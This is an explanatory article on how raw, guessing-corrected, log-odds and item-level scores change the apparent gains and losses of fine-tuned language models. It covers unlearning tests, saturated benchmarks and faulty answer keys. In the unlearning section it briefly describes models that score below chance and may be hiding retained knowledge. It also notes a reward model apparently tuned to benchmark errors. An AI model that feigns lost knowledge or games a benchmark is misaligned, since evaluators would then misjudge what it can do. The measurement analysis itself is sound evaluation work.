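# Raw and scaled score changes in capability evaluations of fine-tuned models

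## Raw scores, scaled scores and what counts as a gain

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually test it before and after the training and report the difference. How large that difference looks depends on the units. A raw score change is the difference between two counts, or two percentages, of correct answers. A scaled score change is the difference after both results have been converted by a formula, for instance to correct for guessing or to place the model relative to its rivals. Even with ordinary numbers, one model can show the larger raw gain while another shows the larger scaled gain. Psychologists and designers of school tests have argued over versions of this problem since the 1930s, long before it came up in AI evaluation.

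### Testing a model twice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which language models are usually trained. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text, images or audio through the model to give it broad knowledge. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, they refine the model for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images, so that it does better in that domain. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Safety training uses the same techniques, most often to make the model refuse harmful requests.

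A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, so a program can mark them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared the results of four small open models before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets, with four settings of the training method and five passes through the data. For four of the datasets, a program used a text-matching rule to extract the final answer from each response and compared it with the key. Accuracy on the trained task rose for nearly all models and tasks, but it rose less in the larger models, which had eight billion parameters.

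The larger models may have gained fewer points because they learned less, or because they had less room to improve. Larger models tend to start with higher scores, and a model that already answers most questions correctly can gain few more points. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The usual worry about safety training is that it lowers performance. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the change in reasoning as performance after safety training minus performance before it, and calls a negative result a "safety tax". Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the loss part of the definition, stating that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *EvalSafetyGap*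 (2026), a later survey, takes the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss. The later survey's position is stronger, because the before-and-after comparison is meant to test whether there is a loss, and a definition that makes the loss inevitable assumes the answer.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it reduces general capability only slightly. The choice of units changes the size of the reported loss, so it can affect whether anyone uses the technique.

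A gain is the score after training minus the score before it, on a stated scale (a negative gain is a loss). It isolates the effect of training only if the questions, instructions and marking are the same both times.

### From marks to scores

The raw score is the number or percentage of items that the marker counts as correct, with no further adjustment. A scaled score is any transformation of the raw score. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, a teaching module for people who work with school tests, explain why test-makers use scaled scores. Two pupils each answer 20 of 30 questions correctly, but in different years and on different versions of the test. If the first year's version was easier, the second pupil has probably achieved more, so the test-maker might convert the first pupil's 20 into a scaled score of 14 and the second pupil's 20 into 15.

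Test-makers choose either a linear or a nonlinear formula to convert raw scores to scaled scores. A linear formula multiplies every score by the same number and adds a constant, so a gain that was twice as large as another stays twice as large. A nonlinear formula can stretch one part of the scale and compress another while keeping the scores in the same order, so the larger of two raw gains can become the smaller one after scaling.

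A developer who tests a model twice on the same 400 questions avoids the problem of using two versions of the test. A similar problem arises when the developer compares that model's gain with a much stronger model's gain, because the two models pick up their extra marks on different questions.

### One test, two models

Suppose two models take a test of 400 multiple-choice items with four options each. Model A answers 200 items correctly (50%) before fine-tuning and 240 (60%) after. Its net gain of 40 items comes from 60 items newly right and 20 newly wrong. Model B goes from 360 correct (90%) to 380 (95%), with 26 items newly right and 6 newly wrong.

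Totals also hide differences between models in real data. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) covers 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BBH, a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks. Two of the models had totals only 14 items apart. When the researchers removed the estimated contribution of the correct answer's category (such as "Yes" or "No") from the scores, the two models moved hundreds of ranks in opposite directions. These were different models rather than one model before and after training, but in either case equal totals can come from quite different sets of answers.

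A gained 10 percentage points and B gained 5. A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages, and people often confuse it with a relative change. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 percentage points, or a relative rise of 20%, because 10 is a fifth of 50.

The comparison reverses if we count errors instead of correct answers. Training cut A's errors from 200 to 160, a 20% reduction, and B's from 40 to 20, a 50% reduction. When the highest possible score is 100%, this percentage reduction equals the normalised gain, which is the gain divided by the difference between the highest possible score and the starting score.

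A third unit is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. At 50% the ratio is 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 60% the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.41. For B the ratio rises from 9 to 19 and the log-odds from 2.20 to 2.94, a gain of 0.75 when calculated from the unrounded values.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 50% to 60% | 90% to 95% |
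| Items newly right, newly wrong | 60, 20 | 26, 6 |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 50% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |

A gained twice as many percentage points as B, but B removed a share of its errors two and a half times as large and gained nearly twice as much in log-odds. All three calculations are correct. Log-odds are nonlinear and stretch the scale towards both ends, so one percentage point is worth about 0.04 in log-odds near 50%, about 0.11 near 90% and about 0.21 near 95%. B's 5 points came near the top of the scale, where each point adds more log-odds.

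Research papers also often report a standardised effect size, which is a difference divided by a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Cohen's d is the best-known version. The result depends on which standard deviation is used, and two papers could use different ones and both call the result an "effect size". One option is the standard deviation of the model's own marks before training, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a proportion correct p, this is √(p(1−p)), which gives 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so their effect sizes are 0.20 and 0.17, which are nearly equal. Another option is the standard deviation of scores across a group of models. If that were 10 points, the effect sizes would be 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and A's gain would again be twice B's.

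### Whether the units are equal

The obvious argument for percentage points is that they count correct answers. Forty more correct answers is a larger increase in the count than twenty more, regardless of any logarithmic transformation. Whether it is also a larger increase in ability depends on what kind of scale a count of correct answers is.

The standard vocabulary comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers can be replaced with any others that still give harder minerals higher values. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, and the only permissible changes are multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant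 and adding a constant to them.

Temperature is his example of an interval scale. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade is twice a rise from 20 to 25. In Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 9 degrees, so the first is still twice the second. Switching from percentages to log-odds can turn a ratio of two to one into about one to two, so percentages and log-odds cannot both be interval scales of the same property, and possibly neither is.

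The argument that a count of correct answers is an inadequate measure of achievement comes from Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*. Ballou was writing about value-added models, which estimate how much a teacher or school has contributed to pupils' progress. These models work properly only if a rise from 15 to 20 represents the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30. Otherwise, a teacher's rating depends partly on where the pupils started. A count of correct answers doesn't meet that condition when the questions differ in difficulty. Ballou accepts that it is valid as a count, like the score of a football game, but says it fails as a measure of achievement beyond the particular test, where it is usually not even ordinal.

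Suppose that, of the two invented models, A learned to answer moderately hard items that B already knew, and B learned to answer very hard items that A still fails. If the test's writers had included half as many of the moderately hard items and twice as many of the very hard ones, and filled the remaining places with easy questions that both models always answer correctly, A would have gained 20 items and B 40. This choice of items would have reversed the ratio of their gains in points without changing either model.

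Ballou also took two sets of seven mathematics items from a testing organisation. One set covered simple addition, subtraction and chart reading, and the other covered fractions, polynomials and solid geometry. He asked 108 of his colleagues, who were faculty members and graduate students, to compare two pupils, one per set, who each start with two correct answers out of seven. The question was which pupil has to learn more mathematics to get all seven right. Both pupils have a raw gain of five items. According to the item response model behind the test (a statistical model that predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty), their gains in ability are equal too. Only 15 respondents said the pupils had to learn the same amount, while 47 chose the pupil with the hard items, 13 chose the pupil with the easy items and 33 said the question had no determinate answer.

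Ballou rightly claims little for this survey, because it was informal and some respondents had replaced "more mathematics" with something like "more hours of study". But their substitution shows that people who want to compare gains at different levels turn to some outside quantity, such as time or teaching effort, which the test score doesn't measure.

Ballou gives the example of a factory where workers' productivity is measured in two ways. A measurement theorist scales it from the daily output of each pairing of worker and machine, while an engineer with a stopwatch measures the share of time each worker spends working. The theorist's measure turns out to be the logarithm of the engineer's, so equal steps on one are unequal steps on the other. Both are legitimate interval scales, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which property it cares about. Similarly,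 there may be no single correct scale for A and B until someone specifies which property the gain is supposed to measure.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's categories as a guide to practice. They argue that the people who build his terms into statistical software have ignored both early criticisms of the scheme and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself was less strict than his reputation suggests. He allowed that averages of ordinal scores often lead to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing them, but wrote that they go wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. That level of caution seems about right for model evaluation. If two models both start near 50% on the same test, and one gains 3 points and the other 10, the curvature of the scale hardly matters. If one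 starts at 50% and the other at 90%, the curvature can reverse which model counts as having improved more.

Using a more elaborate score doesn't remove the difficulty. Ballou notes that researchers routinely use percentiles and standardised scores, and that no one claims they are interval scales. Ho (2013), in *Between the ordinal and the interval*, states that educational score scales are not interval scales. For AI, Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes a leaderboard ranking as ordinal, and his example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from an item response model. Even with such a model, the choice of scale for an underlying ability is arbitrary, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

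An evaluator comparing A and B therefore has to decide which scale to trust to measure how much each model's ability changed, and which scale to report. These can be different scales. The percentage of correct answers may measure ability poorly and still be the score that another researcher can check against the answer key and convert into any of the others.

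## Correcting for guessing

On the 400-item test that models A and B took, random guessing would get about 100 answers right, or 25%. Part of any model's raw score on such a test may therefore be luck. Test-makers correct for this by converting the raw score to a scale on which random guessing scores 0 and answering everything correctly scores 100. This conversion also changes the size of a gain.

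### Deriving the corrected score

Suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among the k options. Let c be the proportion of questions it knows. It gets all of those right, plus one in k of the rest, so the proportion correct, p, will on average be

p = c + (1 − c)/k

Solving for c gives the corrected score:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Calculating from the wrong answers gives the same result. With four options, random guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones on average. Before training, model A had 200 wrong answers, which implies about 67 lucky guesses among its 200 right answers. That leaves about 133 of the 400 questions, or 33.3%, answered correctly without guessing. After training, it had 160 wrong answers, which implies about 53 lucky guesses among its 240 right answers and leaves about 187, or 46.7%.

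Correcting for guessing raises A's gain from 10 points to 13.3. When we subtract one corrected score from another, the 1/k in the numerator cancels and only the division by (1 − 1/k) remains, so the correction multiplies every gain by k/(k − 1), which is 4/3 for four options. B's gain rises from 5 points to 6.7, still half of A's. Each model's share of errors removed stays the same, because the correction multiplies the errors before and after by the same number. In log-odds calculated from the corrected scores, A gains 0.56 and B gains 0.77, so B's gain is about 1.4 times A's, down from nearly double before the correction.

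The multiplier depends on the number of options. A raw gain of 10 points becomes 20 on a two-option test, 13.3 on a four-option test and 11.1 on a ten-option test. A model that learns an answer it used to guess gains only half a mark on average when there are two options, because it was already getting the other half by luck. The correction therefore matters most when someone compares or averages gains from tests with different numbers of options. (It stretches the random error in a gain by the same factor, so the gain is no more certain than before.)

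Real models don't fit the know-or-guess assumption exactly. A model might rule out two of the four options on every question and then guess between the other two. It would score 50% without being sure of any answer, and the formula would estimate that it knew a third of them. If training then taught it the answers to 20% of the questions, its score would rise to 60%. Its scores and its corrected gain of 13.3 points would match A's, but the share of answers it fully knew would have risen by 20 points.

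### A leaderboard on the corrected scale

In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, adopted this correction for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their average score on six benchmarks. The launch post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, points out that random guessing scores about 50 points on a two-option test but almost nothing on a test that asks for a free answer, so raw averages mix scores with different starting points.

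Hugging Face's documentation, *Scores Normalization*, gives the formula above, multiplied by 100. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, a raw score of 60% becomes 46.67. MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, has three parts with different numbers of options, so the leaderboard corrects each part separately and averages the results.

| MuSR part | Options | Raw score | Corrected score |
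|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 2 | 70 | 40 |
| Object placement | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Team allocation | 3 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | | 56.7 | 35 |

Ten more raw points on the murder mysteries would add 20 corrected points to that part, while ten more on object placement would add 12.5. According to the launch post, correcting the scores in effect changes the weight of each benchmark in the average.

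The post illustrates the effect on rankings with two invented models. The first scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, and the second scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. The post mistakenly gives the corrected two-option scores as 0 and "around 1". The formula gives 4 for the score of 52, and 0 for the score of 40 because it is below the guessing rate. The corrected averages are then 2 and 5, so the order still reverses, but by a smaller margin than the post claims.

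Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA after correction for guessing, while the pretrained version scored 19.67. Hugging Face asked whether the extensive instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The raw scores are about 28.7% and 39.8%, so the corrected loss of nearly 15 points is a loss of 11 percentage points in correct answers. The relative losses differ much more, at three quarters of the corrected score and 28% of the raw score.

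Hugging Face also clips scores, setting any below the guessing rate to 0. Without clipping, a model that scores 20% on a four-option test before fine-tuning and 30% after has corrected scores of −6.7 and 6.7, a gain of 13.3 points. With clipping, the first score becomes 0 and the gain halves to 6.7. A model that rose from 15% to 25% would show no gain. Clipping likewise shrinks or hides losses when a model ends up below chance.

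Clipping also inflates the scores of models that only guess. On 400 four-option items, a guesser's raw score varies around 25% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Clipping raises negative corrected scores to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the average corrected score is about 1.2. This does little harm in a ranking, since few readers care which of two guessers is ahead, but it discards information needed for a before-and-after comparison. An evaluator should therefore calculate the gain from unclipped scores.

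The formula also needs the right value of k. For MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the leaderboard used a guessing rate of 1/10. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, Hugging Face user ekurtic pointed out that only 83% of the questions have ten options, while the rest have between three and nine. Hugging Face's staff agreed and explained that they had used ten throughout for consistency. They welcomed a proposal to group the questions by number of options, correct each group separately, and average the results, but later closed the discussion for inactivity.

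The error probably had little effect on gains. The true guessing rate must lie between 10.2%, if all the questions without ten options had nine, and 14.0%, if they all had three. At 14.0%, a random guesser would get a corrected score of 4.4 instead of 0, which matters when reporting a weak model's score. A raw gain of 10 points, spread evenly over the questions, would become 11.1 with the leaderboard's rate and at most 11.6 with the true one. The proposed repair could have distorted scores more if it had weighted every group equally. If the test had included questions with every number of options from three to ten, the ten-option questions would have made up 83% of the test but only an eighth of the score. Weighting each group by its number of questions avoids this.

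### Correcting the individual changes

A corrected score is still a total, in which newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that these changes shouldn't cancel out, because knowing one US president doesn't compensate for forgetting another. They compare each answer before and after training and sort the questions into four outcomes:

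| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | Retention (A: 180) | Forgetting (A: 20) |
| Wrong before training | Backward transfer (A: 60) | Non-acquisition (A: 140) |

The numbers in brackets are for the invented model A. Its forgetting rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%, and its backward transfer is 15%.

Some of these changes will be luck. If the proportion correct is p₁ before training and p₂ after, the know-or-guess assumption puts the lucky answers before training at (1 − p₁)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the proportion wrong after training to estimate how much forgetting comes from chance:

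F_chance = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

The correction subtracts the chance term from the observed forgetting and sets any negative result to 0. For backward transfer, the chance term is the proportion of wrong answers before training multiplied by the proportion of lucky guesses after it, which gives the same product. For A, this is 0.5 × 0.4 / 3, or 6.7%, so adjusted forgetting is 0 and adjusted backward transfer is 8.3%. For B, the chance term is only 0.17%, adjusted forgetting is 1.3%, and adjusted backward transfer is 6.3%.

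The adjustment subtracts the same amount from both rates, so their difference still equals the raw gain unless either rate is clipped. B's difference is still 5 points. The adjustment removes lucky changes from each rate but, unlike the corrected score, doesn't multiply the net gain by 4/3.

The paper's example is a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. It gives the raw forgetting as 10% and the adjusted forgetting as "only about 6%", but the printed formula gives 8%. Raw forgetting can equal the net loss of 10% only if no question changes from wrong to right, and the formula then subtracts a chance term of 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) kept both the formula and the 6% in the later version, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The chance-corrected score falls from 73.3 to 60, a loss of 13.3 points.

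Correcting the scores for guessing enlarges the measured loss in this example, while adjusting the count of forgotten answers for guessing shrinks it. Suppose a test has 300 questions. Before training, the model gets 240 right, of which it knows 220 and guesses 20. After training, it gets 210 right, of which it knows 180 and guesses 30. It knows 40 fewer answers, or 13.3% of the test, but the raw score falls by only 30 because it guesses ten more correctly. The corrected score falls by the full 40. The adjustment for forgetting deals with a different error. Some answers that went from right to wrong were lucky guesses the first time, so the model lost no knowledge when it later missed them. The corrected score is the right measure of the net change in known answers, but measuring how much the model forgot, without offsetting any gains, requires item-by-item counts.

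The adjustment's two stated assumptions are that the model guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The formula requires a stronger assumption, that a question the model guessed correctly before training is no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly afterwards, but models tend to miss the questions they don't know. If a model knows the same 60% of the answers both times and guesses afresh on the rest, it scores 70% both times, and 7.5% of its answers go from right to wrong by luck. The formula subtracts only 3%, so the other 4.5% looks like forgetting even though the model still knows everything it knew before. If a model instead repeats its old guesses, few answers change by luck and the formula subtracts too much. Running the original model twice would show directly how many answers change without training.

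Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subdomains. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, with some randomness in the choice of words. The 2026 version lists 18 datasets, and the six additional ones are mathematics tests with free-form answers. It also reports at least three runs per dataset and defines moderate forgetting as 15%, give or take 5, and anything less as low.

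The results below come from the 2025 version, and model sizes are in billions of parameters. Its tables also list the most each model could have forgotten or gained. Under the paper's definitions, these limits are the chance-corrected scores before and after training, so readers can compare the two corrections.

| Training | Model | Adjusted forgetting (%) | Adjusted backward transfer (%) | Corrected score before and after |
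|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | Qwen2.5 Coder (7) | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 to 57.6 |
| Further pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math (7) | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 to 50.1 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct (8) | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 to 55.1 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1 Distill Llama (8) | 9.3 | 15.4 | 54.5 to 62.1 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, little data | s1.1 (32) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 to 76.9 |
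| Reasoning training of a tuned model, much data | INTELLECT-2 (32) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 79.0 to 79.2 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, much data | OpenMath2 (8) | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 to 21.1 |

The Llama 3.1 row gives the strongest reason to count changes item by item. Instruction tuning moved the corrected score by only 0.6 points, yet by the adjusted figures the model lost about a tenth of the answers and gained about as many others. The changes were uneven, with 25.3% forgetting on culture questions and 19.3% backward transfer in mathematics. However, the culture category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

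Reasoning training of base models brought the largest gains, up to 35.0% in mathematics for R1 Distill Llama. Larger models tended to forget less. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. When developers trained already tuned models on large reasoning datasets, forgetting ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the spread. Merging the weights from before and after training, a remedy some researchers recommend, didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

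The two corrections give different results on real data for OpenMath2. Its adjusted forgetting exceeds its adjusted backward transfer by 24.6 points, while its corrected score falls by 33.4 points, close to 4/3 as much. Lucky guessing can't explain a loss that large under either correction. Differences of two or three points between training methods are less certain, given how much apparent forgetting can remain after the formula is applied. Harmon and colleagues also warn that adjusted forgetting doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge, since some models gave answers in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

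### When the aim is to remove knowledge

Guessing causes a different problem when developers want the score to fall, as in unlearning, where they train a model to remove particular knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Many use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a multiple-choice test from 2024 that is still used in papers from 2026. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) lists its three subjects as biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and pairs it with MMLU, a general knowledge test, to check that the model has kept its other knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) puts the guessing rate at 25%, and both it and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treat lower accuracy as a sign of more successful unlearning.

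That reading works while the score is well above 25%. At 25% the score can't show how much knowledge remains, so two unlearning methods can both reach it and leave very different amounts behind. A model trained to answer "C" to everything would score about 25% on a test whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, however much knowledge it retained. So would a model that retained the knowledge to answer 10% of the questions, always chose a wrong option on another 30% and guessed on the remaining 60%. The scoring program in *Unlearners Can Lie* also takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a correct option that drops from first place to a close second counts the same as one that drops to last.

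When a model scores near chance on a multiple-choice test, adding a "don't know" option can help separate guessing from declining to answer. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after unlearning with a method called RMU and 94.2% after unlearning with another called NPO. The paper takes the NPO result, together with sample answers, as evidence that the knowledge had gone. But a model that had learned to decline such questions would also choose the fifth option, even if it still had the knowledge, and the paper also reports that the NPO model often produced gibberish.

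A total score can mislead even when it is above chance. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) used the pattern of a model's answers to estimate which concepts it still knew after unlearning. Across eight unlearning methods, these estimates mostly rose and fell with accuracy, but models whose total scores suggested at least partial unlearning were still proficient in particular areas.

The right target after unlearning may not be 25% either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, reports a human check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, 20 of which tested harmless knowledge. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 58% before unlearning. The paper calculates that the score would be about 30% if unlearning took the model down to chance on the 108 dangerous questions and left it at 58% on the harmless ones. If the model instead got all the harmless questions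 right, the score would be 37%, which is what the proposed method reached. A score of 37% can therefore mean that the method removed either all of what it should have or only about three quarters of it.

*SHRED* (2026) questions the target for another reason. Researchers often unlearn a collection of texts released with the benchmark, assuming that a model without those texts would have to guess. *SHRED* searched the collection for longer words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Word matching is crude, since a text can convey a fact in other words. Still, a model that had lost everything in the collection could probably answer a fair number of the cybersecurity questions from what it learned elsewhere.

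A score well below 25% on four-option questions is a warning sign, because a model with no information about the answers should average 25%. A score of 10% over many questions means that the model's choices still depend on which option is correct. Someone who ruled out the model's choice each time and guessed among the other three would score 30%, better than chance. The cause may be harmless, such as wrong options that match common misconceptions, or a tendency to choose a letter that is rarely correct. But if the model scored well before unlearning, it may have learned to avoid the right answers, which it can do only if it retains some information about them.

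Some measures give better scores to models that fall below chance. *EvoMU* (2026) scores forgetting as 1 minus the accuracy on the biology questions, so a model at chance (25%) gets 0.75 and a model with 15% accuracy gets 0.85. *UnlearningSoup* takes the root mean square of the biology and cybersecurity accuracies. A model at chance in both subjects gets 25%, but so does a model with 10% in biology and 34% in cybersecurity, even though it retains some cybersecurity knowledge. Clipping the scores at the guessing rate would remove the advantage of falling below chance, but it would also make a biology score of 10% look like guessing. The unclipped score is therefore the better one to publish for tests of removed knowledge.

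## Ceilings, and gains measured against the room left

Guessing sets a floor on meaningful scores, and a test also has a ceiling, which is the highest score a fully capable model can reach. A model's headroom is the distance from its starting score to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, model A had 50 points of headroom before fine-tuning and model B had 10. To match A's 10-point gain, B would have had to answer every question correctly.

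A ceiling shrinks gains well before a model reaches it. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains the answers to 100 of the 400 questions, picked at random, and each model learns all of them. Before training, model A answered about 50 of the 100 correctly, so its score rises by about 50 questions, or 12.5 points. Model B answered about 90 correctly, so its score rises by about 10 questions, or 2.5 points. A's gain is five times B's, even though both models learned the same answers.

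### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark bunch together near the top, and researchers then call the benchmark saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated if its top scores are too close together to separate the models statistically and are also near the highest score that seems attainable. They call it "stagnated" if the top scores are close together but the models still have room to improve.

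To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, both as proportions. For a test with n items, they calculate

n_eff = √n

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is roughly how far chance would typically move that difference. R is the gap between the two models divided by SE. If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

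A standard error is normally calculated from the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues replace that number with its square root, n_eff. They do this because benchmark sizes run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise appear hardly saturated. On a 400-item test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, n_eff is 20, the standard error is 7.5 points and the index is 0.93, in the "very high" band. Using 400 in the formula instead of 20 gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an index of 0.24, in the "low" band.

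Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. The count of 29 depends on using the square root of the number of items, because using the full number would lower the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

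The index also leaves out half of the definition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models tied at 40% therefore get the same index as five tied at 98%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against taking a cluster of low scores as a sign that the task is solved. The difference matters for measuring gains because a model at 40% may have 60 points left to gain from a better training method, while a model at 98% has almost none.

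Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

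Some tasks may have a ceiling below 100% even if every question is sound. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that no model can reliably produce the expected output when the prompt leaves out information that determines it. A developer can sometimes supply what is missing, such as a document or a fuller specification. But in creative writing, the expected output depends partly on the reader's taste, which no extra context would settle. Majumdar applied the saturation index to four types of benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks levelled off well below the maximum. That pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if current models shared a weakness in writing that later ones could overcome.

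### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. A test with faulty questions therefore has a ceiling below 100%, and recent audits suggest that many well-known benchmarks have such questions.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model repairs real software and automated tests check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that about 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected many repairs that worked.

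Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and a rise from 70% to 75% would use 37% of the headroom instead of 17%. The real ceiling is uncertain because some of the 82 may be very hard rather than impossible. A model can also pass a faulty problem if it saw the accepted fix during training. Akhtar and colleagues, citing OpenAI, note that scores on this benchmark increasingly reflect such exposure.

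FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had more widespread errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. It addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 in the full set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Of the original 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 removed, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru.

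The news aggregator Backlist, in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore made little difference to anyone who used the benchmark only to rank models. But a developer who tested a model on the old version before training and on the new version afterward would have credited training with some of the increase that came from the correction.

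Reviewing every question by hand takes a lot of work, so Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty items using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to match the answer key on a sound item, but may be less likely to match it when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted an item response model that gives each item its own ceiling, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. For each item, they then compared a version of the item response model with the ceiling fixed at 1 to a version with it fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second version fitted the answers better.

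This procedure flagged 874 of the 19,164 items in the fit. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Some of the errors came from automatic rules that marked an answer correct for meeting a formal requirement, and others were carried over from an older benchmark into a newer one.

GPT-5.4, a language model, produced these percentages by combining several strong models' judgements of each item. Flagging also depends on strong models disagreeing with the answer key, so a misconception they share could cause a sound item to be both flagged and judged faulty. But Land and Bikel examined flagged items by hand, and some of the errors they print are clear, such as a reference answer stating that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

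Taken at face value, the audit's results imply that about 700 of the 19,164 items (nearly 4%) are faulty. If strong models were marked wrong on all of those items and no others, the average ceiling would be about 96%. The ceiling could be lower, because GPT-5.4 also classified 3% of the unflagged items as mislabelled or subjective.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model in the audit trained to score other models' answers (a reward model), matched the answer key on 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it had seen the benchmark data in training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. A model that has learned the errors in a key can score above the ceiling for correct answers, and part of its gain then comes from reproducing those errors.

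### Getting more from a saturated test

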